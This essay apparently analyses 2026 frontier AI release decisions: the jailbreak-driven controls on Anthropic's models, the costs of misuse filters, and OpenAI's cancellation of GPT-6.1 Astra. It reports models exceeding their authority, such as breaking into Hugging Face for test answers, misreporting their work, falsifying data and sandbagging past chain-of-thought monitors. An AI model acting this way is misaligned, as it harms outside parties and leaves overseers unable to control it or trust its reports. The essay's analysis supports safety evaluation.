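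Better filters could not have resolved all of the government's worries. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave Mythos to more organisations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications firm they suspected of ties to China. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, celebrated the controls. His reaction makes it harder to accept the technical explanation as complete. Sacks denied that the controls had any connection with the earlier disputes.

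### Anthropic's case against recall

Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company wrote that the standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to everyone.

Anthropic's claim follows if every model has narrow jailbreaks, as the company suspects and as many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan. But the government meant to apply its standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above, which by the government's account meant one developer in June. So Anthropic overstated the immediate effect, though the number of models above a fixed bar was bound to grow. By the end of June, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. By December, even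 an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. A rule against any narrow bypass would by now have affected several developers.

Anthropic's other argument was about this particular bypass. The report showed Fable 5 identifying a number of software flaws and producing code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. In the earlier formula, m for this bypass was close to zero.

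This is strong evidence that the reported bypass did no harm by itself. Anthropic ran the tests and had much to gain from the result, but others can easily check the claim because the comparison models are public. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its export controls.

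R Street Institute, a think tank, compared jailbreaks to ordinary software flaws, which developers patch all the time without anyone calling it a national security crisis. The comparison is too harsh on AI companies in one respect. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers it controls, so a new filter protects everyone at once, whereas hospitals that are slow to install ordinary software patches stay exposed. But a new filter does nothing about exploits that attackers have already collected.

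### The open letter and Katie Moussouris

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. Defense One (2026) counted "30-plus", Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported over 40 on the Sunday evening after the shutdown, and SC Media counted 126 in the following week. The SC Media count is the best figure for the letter's eventual size, although the letter was still open to new names. The signatories included at least 26 current or former security chiefs.

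iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories acknowledged the hazard that such models can find flaws and write working exploits. They called the models "quite good" at this but "not uniquely good", and argued that the reported bypass had produced only defensive work. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could demonstrate a flaw, which helps both attackers and defenders, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

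Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. They are at least in tension, because the letter says both that the government had taken the best models away from defenders and that other models could do the same things. Both claims can be true if the bypass exposed only common abilities while the whole model could do much more. But Fable 5's filters already blocked so much security work that, according to the letter, they were a joke among security professionals on launch day. Defenders therefore lost less from the withdrawal of Fable 5 than the letter implies. The withdrawal of Mythos 5 probably hurt them more, though it affected only the few organisations that had it.

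Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the controls, said that some signatories were now playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. This is a fair point about their consistency, but someone can fear what Mythos does without filters and still think this bypass is trivial.

Katie Moussouris had more information than most of the other signatories because Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would only make the model worse for defence. She thought the researchers had got the model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, which is work that defenders need a model to do.

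Her prediction was half right. Within three weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, so some fix was possible. But Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the damage she had warned of. The fix also did little to stop an attacker who wanted those particular results, because the system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

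### What strict filters cost

At launch, at least 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions ran without any rerouting, according to Fortune (2026). The rerouting mostly affected people working in security, biology and chemistry. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model's return, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Anthropic said it would work on telling misuse from legitimate requests.

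False alarms are common partly because attackers are rare. Suppose people make a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter blocks 99 percent of the malicious requests and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It blocks 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. A defender whose requests are repeatedly blocked may reasonably conclude that the filter is badly made, even though it misses only ten malicious requests.

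The earlier formula left this cost out. If f is the share of the model's benefit that users lose to false alarms, the monthly cost of a general release is

**A × m × s + f × D**

In the earlier example with two invented experts, Holt puts A × m at $200 million a month and Reed puts it at $40 million. Both put D at $60 million and the cost of a restricted release at $24 million. The table shows how each would assess three possible filters, in millions of dollars a month.

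| Filter | Misuse let through (s) | Benefit lost (f) | Cost to Holt | Cost to Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | 10% | 26 | 10 |
| Strict | 2% | 20% | 16 | 12.8 |
| More accurate | 2% | 10% | 10 | 6.8 |

Holt would keep the model restricted with the loose filter and release it with the strict one. Reed would release it with either, and thinks the strict filter makes things worse. They agree on every measurement of the filters but want different ones because they disagree about how much harm the filters prevent. In July, Anthropic moved from loose towards strict filtering with a new classifier. The more accurate filter, which stops more misuse without blocking more honest work, is the only one that both would consider an improvement.

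### The pause in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches. It did so because it had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Some coverage confused the pause on releases with another announcement in the same essay, a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train Anthropic's next model. The training delay has a target date in January, while the pause on releases depends on the classifiers and applies only to new models. Customers kept the models they already had, a point Rojas (2026) makes about the training delay in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

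A filter that is good enough for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one. Anthropic therefore may not have adopted the government's view when it withheld models in November because its safeguards were imperfect, even though it had objected in June to a recall over an imperfect safeguard. Leaving false alarms aside, the safeguards on the first model had to stop more than 88 percent of misuse before Holt would accept a general release. That threshold rises to 94 percent if the next model doubles the harm attackers could do with it and brings no extra benefit, but stays at 88 percent if the benefits double too. Anthropic's pause therefore makes most sense if it expects the danger from its new models to grow faster than their usefulness, at least for now.

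Amodei also wants a version of this rule in law. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. In June, officials told Axios something similar about models at the level of Mythos. They and Amodei now agree that stronger models need stronger safeguards, but this doesn't settle how strong those safeguards must be.

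Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic announced the pause amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, and that its shares rose on the news. Such delays may well be costly, as Amodei said, but the pause is less convincing as a sign of sacrifice than it would be if the shares had fallen.

### What would count as good enough

Anthropic's own goal for Fable 5 was to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attacks quickly. In June it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

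- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could get hold of it

The June proposal left open how to combine the scores, which can greatly affect how serious a jailbreak appears. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and a jailbreak gives no advantage over existing tools (0), works for one kind of task (1), takes no effort to use (3) and is widely available online (3). Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which looks moderately serious, but multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying fits Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report, since a jailbreak that offers nothing new can do no extra harm however many people have it. Officials who treat every bypass as a sign of weak safeguards would prefer to add the scores.

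The scale also doesn't specify when a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banks. Officials who believe in stopping first would want the model offline well before a jailbreak was used that way.

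In June, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Two weeks later they settled for a filter that stopped one known technique, together with promises of earlier testing and faster warnings. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had immediately moved to fix the problem or pause access. The government will apparently accept imperfect filters from a developer that reacts quickly, and a developer can promise a quick reaction much more easily than a perfect filter.

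The open letter's signatories wanted restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. A stricter classifier would disappoint them even if it ended Anthropic's pause. To satisfy them, Anthropic would need to reduce false alarms or give defenders an easy way to get an exemption. It could show progress to both groups by publishing how much misuse and how much legitimate work each new classifier blocks on the same set of requests.

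Neither figure will do much to reassure people who worry mainly about a rare disaster, because a single universal jailbreak could cause one even if the average is good. They care more about how quickly Anthropic notices and closes such a jailbreak. If attackers found two universal jailbreaks a year and each caused $20 million of harm a day, closing them in ten days would mean $400 million of harm a year, and closing them in one day would mean $40 million. Anthropic set up a team in June to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. A fast response limits only damage that builds up over days, so it would not help much if an attacker needed just one afternoon with the unlocked model.

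## When the model itself behaves badly

Misuse filters are designed to catch users with bad intentions. They do little when an honest customer gives a model a harmless task and the model does something the customer didn't authorise, or misreports what it did. OpenAI named both faults when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a serious example of this kind of misconduct. Models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models, to get the answers to a hacking test. OpenAI had asked them to solve the test, not to attack another company. In a letter to OpenAI, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted that one of the models was not yet on sale and that the attack used a previously unknown software flaw.

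### A danger with no attacker

The defenders' case for wide access is strong for software flaws but weak for a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. Defenders can use a model's hacking ability, but they gain nothing from this tendency, and customers can't repair it because only the developer can retrain the model. Wide use does expose faults, but a trial with a few customers would reveal many of them.

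The baseline also changes. For misuse, the comparison is with the most dangerous model that attackers can already get. A customer with honest work would otherwise use some other model, often the developer's previous one. If the new model behaves worse than that one, the release adds harm even if another company sells something worse still:

**Added harm per task = (new failure rate − old failure rate) × average harm per failure**

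Suppose a new model saves its users $2 more per task than the old one, but takes a serious unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks instead of 1 in 2,000. The extra failures outweigh the savings if each does more than $4,000 of damage on average. Reading a few private messages might do less damage than that, while deleting a customer database would do far more. So a developer has to know how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen.

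Andrea Baronchelli's comparison with a car whose brakes sometimes fail fits this danger better than it would fit Mythos. Bad brakes hurt the buyer and anyone in the way, however careful the driver, and only the manufacturer can fix the fault in every car. But all brakes fail occasionally, so someone has to decide how often is too often. Taken literally, the comparison would rule out every model that sometimes misbehaves, including those already on sale.

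Developers could instead warn customers and let them decide whether to take the risk. But a warning helps little when the model misreports its actions, because a customer who is told that a job went well has little reason to check. A warning to customers also does nothing to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

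GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, was due in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI had designed it to do harder tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for how it described its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

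The improvement and the faults may have the same cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most misconduct in coding to a combination of eagerness to finish the task and reading the user's instructions too generously. A less lazy model keeps trying when something blocks it, including when someone put the block there to stop it.

Jain's statement did not include failure rates or specify the threshold. Fazl Barez told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by "scope and authorisation". Barez took the phrase to mean that a goal does not authorise every action that might help achieve it.

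Without the figures, outsiders can't tell how badly the model behaved or, as Baronchelli noted, how likely it was to cause harm. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that the company had released, misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been twice as deceptive as GPT-6 Astra and still only half as deceptive as Sol, or it could have been more deceptive than both.

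Baronchelli, Barez and Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, all welcomed the decision. Baronchelli wanted companies to continue research but slow deployment until they had dealt with such risks. But Newman-Griffis said that slowing development "isn't the point" and that enforceable rules mattered more.

Barez mainly warned that tests cannot show everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to do better on the test it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. Barez wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests, and a way to notice and stop a model that crosses a boundary. Baronchelli added that tests of a single agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cannot always predict what a group of interacting agents will do, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. If so, the failure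 rate per task may rise as more people use a model, which the formula above does not allow for.

No expert seems to have argued publicly that the cancellation was unnecessary. One could argue that instructions and permission checks would contain the faults. In OpenAI's tests of office work, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for approval cut its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. A similar reduction might have made GPT-6.1 Astra good enough for many jobs. But a user who approves an action relies on the model's description of it, so this protection is weakest for a model that also misreports what it does.

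### Why GPT-6 Astra passed

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks before it cancelled the successor. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for hacking, the higher of the two levels in its safety framework. The release began with businesses so they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That order gives defenders a head start on attackers, but it protects less against the model's own misconduct, because businesses have many of the accounts and records that a misbehaving agent could damage.

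OpenAI's case for the release was that GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often each model misbehaved. OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke misconduct, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
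| Attacked a decoy system during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, with instructions on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Took a seriously objectionable action in a replay of real coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the tests involving the automatic reviewer and the warnings after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. The model could not have been trained on these tests, so they partly meet Barez's demand for evidence from outside training.

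The replay used 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to its models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final step, had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there, and used another AI system to simulate how the files and programs would respond. A monitor then graded the results and flagged 34 of Astra's and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

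That is about one serious incident in 1,600 tasks, down from one in 740. OpenAI warns that customers' tasks differ from its staff's, so the rates may not apply to customers. Even if they did, a safer model can cause more incidents in total if people use it more. If customers gave GPT-6 Astra three times as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have about 40 percent more serious incidents.

Outside testers were less reassured. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), the model attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to win their developers' trust. When the rules prohibited internet use more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs. The attacks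 were simulated, and the institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to the model suspecting that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI's decoy test and the institute's test both gave GPT-6 Astra a very hard hacking exercise and a tempting target outside the exercise. The model misbehaved in none of the runs on one test and in 12 percent on the other, and the rate depended heavily on how clearly the rules were written. As Barez warned, a perfect score on one test of a model's restraint is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave on the next.

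Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Astra reasoned at its greatest length, about half of all samples mentioned that it might be in a test. If signs of a test caused the good behavior, the model may behave differently with customers. Apollo had three days to test the model and did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about it either way.

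### Better behaved but harder to monitor

GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like these write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote there than Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

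This also affects how to read the replay results, because the monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought. If the monitor caught 90 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious incidents, its 73 flags represent about 81 incidents. GPT-6 Astra's 34 flags would represent the same number if the monitor caught only 42 percent of its incidents. A drop that large in the catch rate is possible but not very likely. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions can be recognized without reading the model's reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra also did better on tests that scored only the models' actions. The improvement is probably real, but smaller than the drop in flags.

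OpenAI released the model anyway because it sees good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. Someone who doubts that tests can establish good behaviour will treat monitoring as the main protection, because it can catch failures that the tests missed. On that view, a model that scores better on the tests but reveals less to a monitor may be more dangerous.

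Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI on 9 September why it had deployed a model that it knew was better at evading oversight, weeks after its agents had broken into other companies. *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, from the Chinese news site TMTPost, reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to OpenAI the next day, asking it to publish the risk criteria by which it had approved GPT-6 Astra. Van Hollen also wanted OpenAI to stop offering its models to the public at once if it could not show that people could monitor them well enough.

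The system card suggests only a comparative criterion. OpenAI was confident in releasing GPT-6 Astra because it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions. A rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than the last one would allow GPT-6 Astra and, if the press reports are right, block GPT-6.1 Astra, which would make OpenAI's two decisions consistent.

But such a rule does not show that either model was safe enough. GPT-5.6 Sol was easy to beat, since it was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, according to Representative Casar's office. The rule also becomes stricter each time a model improves, so OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra if GPT-6 Astra had behaved worse. Van Hollen was asking for a fixed standard, which would avoid this problem. OpenAI may have one, since Jain spoke of a bar, but she did not specify it in her statement.

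Some experts objected more to the precedent the model set than to the model itself. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, a design in which a model can pass its work through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Several safety researchers feared that other companies would copy the method and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause the model's greater control over its chain of thought. Even so, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

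This objection is hard to meet by holding back one model. Rivals can read about a design and adopt it even if the first model to use it is not on sale. A shared standard would do more, but it would have to cover how companies train models as well as which ones they release.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the cost of waiting

OpenAI published the system card for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers would have had GPT-6.1 Astra at some point in October, so they waited between two and a half and seven weeks for a replacement, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The cancellation met so little opposition partly because it delayed a moderate upgrade by only a few weeks, whereas withholding Mythos kept a new ability from most defenders for months.

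The short gap may mean that OpenAI could correct the faults quickly, or that it was already developing a better model. Barez's warning applies in either case. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so the company was still examining its models' honesty when it released GPT-6.2. Good scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would be encouraging, but tests that OpenAI or outsiders wrote after training would provide better evidence.

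Outsiders would need results for GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 Astra on the same tests to judge whether the cancellation was worthwhile. A large improvement from 6.1 to 6.2 would show that the wait spared customers a real danger. If the two scored about the same, OpenAI either cancelled a model that was good enough or released one that was not. Publishing the cancelled model's scores would do OpenAI little harm, since nobody can buy the model, and would show other developers where one company drew the line.

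### Keeping a model inside the company

Axios's November report on the internal-use debate at Anthropic and OpenAI drew on more than two dozen sources. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. The number of sources makes it likely that the concern is serious, but it doesn't show what share of the staff agrees.

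An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI was running the models internally and had lowered their guardrails for the test, and the agent spent more than four days loose on the internet, according to Casar's office. Developers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a model may be more dangerous in a test than after release.

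Sending a model to outside testers carries a similar risk. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during tests.

| Source of harm | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| Customers who misuse the model | Removes it |
| Misconduct in customers' systems | Removes it |
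| Misconduct during training and tests | Leaves it |
| Misconduct in the developer's own systems | Leaves it, and may increase it |
| Theft of the model's weights | Leaves most of it |
| Misuse by the developer or its staff | Leaves it |

Anthropic's reply is a good reason to make internal use safer, but not to release the model. Staff usually keep using a model after its release, so the internal risks remain and customers' use adds to them.

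The exception is when withholding a model leads the company to use it more. Suppose customers would give a model 100 times as many tasks as staff do, but a failure inside the company does 50 times as much harm, because agents there can reach the systems that train and monitor other models. If each customer failure counts as one unit of harm, a release causes 100 units outside the company for every 50 inside. Keeping the model internal removes two-thirds of the total. But if staff use the computers that would have served customers to run three times as many tasks, the harm inside rises to 150 units, the same total as if the company had released the model.

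The employees' reasons for opposing release also count against internal use. Mills's sources said training by trial and error teaches models to game their rewards, sometimes by evading safety rules. They also said the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A developer relies on the same monitoring to control a model it uses internally. If that monitoring no longer works, withholding the model protects customers but not the company or anyone its agents can reach over the internet. This is why some insiders want to stop training new models altogether.

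Those who think the problem is fixable can point to the controls OpenAI introduced after the attack on Hugging Face. It now encrypts stored copies of models in the GPT-6 Astra class and monitors everything they do with tools. The system alerts people who can stop the work. A model must also pass tests of its conduct before staff can use it, and their use is limited at first. In effect, OpenAI now makes two release decisions, one for staff and one for the public. If GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were bad enough to keep it from customers, the question arises whether staff should use it either, since they might give it access to more sensitive systems.

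One compromise in that debate is to sell outsiders narrower products based on the internal models. This should work best where people can check the result without trusting the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check each step of a proof. A business that lets an agent manage its payments has to check what the agent did as well as what it produced, which requires records that the agent cannot alter.

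## How much evidence is needed and where the burden of proof falls

An estimate of how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm would have helped outsiders judge its cancellation, but they could still have disagreed. Two experts who put the same probability on the same harm may make opposite decisions because they disagree about whether it would be worse to release a harmful model or to hold back a safe one.

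### The cost of each mistake

A developer can go wrong by releasing a model that does serious harm, which costs L, or by withholding a model that would have been safe, which costs C. If the probability of serious harm is p, releasing the model has an expected cost of p × L, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Withholding is the cheaper choice when

**p > C / (C + L)**

Suppose two experts, Ames and Bell, both put the probability that releasing a model would be harmful at 5 percent and the cost of needless withholding at $100 million. Ames thinks a harmful release would cost $900 million, nine times as much, so Ames would withhold the model only if the probability were above 10 percent, and therefore releases it. Bell thinks a harmful release would cost $9.9 billion, or 99 times as much, which lowers the cut-off to 1 percent, so Bell would hold the model back.

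Bell may be counting a rare disaster that Ames leaves out, or may consider the same injuries worse than Ames does. More tests will settle their argument only if they bring the estimated probability below 1 percent or above 10 percent.

The cut-off also determines who has to produce the evidence. Bell would hold back an untested model with an estimated 5 percent chance of being harmful, so the burden of proof is on the developer. If every safe model passes the developer's safety test, the test must catch at least 81 percent of harmful models for a pass to bring Bell's estimate below 1 percent. Ames would release the untested model, so the burden is on anyone who wants to stop it, and they need evidence that is a little over twice as likely to turn up if the model is harmful as if it is safe.

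People who argue about the burden of proof are therefore often arguing about C and L without saying so.

### Error costs in science

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. We want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

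One objection is that scientists could report the probability and let someone else decide what to do about it. For example, model testers would report the probability that a model is dangerous, and a company or government would choose the cut-off for holding it back. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has already accepted, on incomplete evidence, the claim that the probability is 5 percent.

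Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) how early such judgements enter research. In the studies she examined on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a carcinogen than about needless regulation has reason to say that a borderline slide shows a tumour, and one with the opposite priorities has reason not to.

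AI testers also have to judge borderline cases. In OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, a stricter monitor would have flagged more than 34 of GPT-6 Astra's actions. If testers lean towards caution and readers of their results also apply a low cut-off, the same caution is counted twice. Testers could report how much the rate would change if they classified every doubtful case one way or the other.

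### Precaution and its main criticism

The precautionary principle is a rule in environmental policy for acting on incomplete evidence. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions of the principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology.

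The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer of a frontier model is quite good, because the clearest evidence of harm comes after the harm has happened and the developer has far better access to the model than anyone who might object. OpenAI accepted a similar burden for an earlier stage of its work on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that a safety case for AI could easily be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

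The main criticism of precaution is that withholding carries risks too. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A general release of Mythos would have helped attackers, and the restriction left most defenders without it, so nobody could prove either course safe. Anyone applying the strong version can avoid this problem only by ignoring the risk of withholding, which means setting C to zero in the formula. The cut-off is then also zero, so any chance of harm is enough to block a release.

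Sunstein accepted a narrower version for catastrophes, which is roughly Bell's position. A very low cut-off makes sense if a release might cause a disaster that society could not recover from and withholding the model means only an ordinary loss.

The narrower version helps less when people see a potential disaster on both sides. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This argument is much stronger against stopping all development than against holding back one finished model, since the developer can keep working in the meantime. Ames and Bell could both agree with Amodei that developers can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small".

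### Releases that nobody can undo

Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 in one evening, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights.

Suppose a harmful model does $20 million of damage a day, and withholding a safe one costs $400 million. If the developer hosts the model, notices the damage and withdraws it after 30 days, the total damage, L, is $600 million and the cut-off probability of harm is 40 percent. If the developer publishes the weights and the damage continues for two years, L is $14.6 billion and the cut-off is just under 3 percent. An expert who puts the probability of harm at 10 percent should support the hosted release and oppose publishing the weights.

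The example slightly understates the harm from the hosted model, because withdrawing it does not take back what attackers have already made with it. It also assumes that C is the same in both cases. Tse and colleagues list benefits that only open weights provide. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Outside researchers can study the model's inner workings and check the developer's claims, and defenders depend less on a few suppliers. These benefits raise C and therefore the cut-off, but in the example C would have to be about four times as large to raise the cut-off for open weights to 10 percent.

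A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo their publication. A short delay is therefore valuable if the developer uses it to learn something. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out.

OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. To test what an attacker might turn the model into, OpenAI's researchers had trained it further to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better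 at biology than open-weight models from other developers.

This was the right kind of test, because users of open weights can remove safeguards and add abilities. It took OpenAI a few weeks, and a bad result could have prevented an irreversible mistake. However, the researchers could try only the methods they knew in 2025, and attackers can also use methods invented later.

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by leaving cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety engineers would like this approach in principle, because product-safety standards rank a safe design above guards, which can fail, and guards above warnings, which people may ignore. A filter on an open-weight model is a guard that any user can remove, so leaving the material out of training should protect people better.

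The protection was modest. K3.1 Pro's score on the hacking test fell by only about a tenth, and someone with suitable data can train the missing knowledge back in. Tse and colleagues point out that doing this to the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But only one of them has to succeed, because it can then share its altered model with everyone else.

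### Weak evidence about biology

With Mythos, experts had thousands of real flaws to argue about. They have much less evidence on whether AI helps people make biological weapons, so more depends on the burden of proof.

The best experiment so far is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

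Those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the completion rate roughly seven times in ten. The novices with AI did somewhat better than those without it on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

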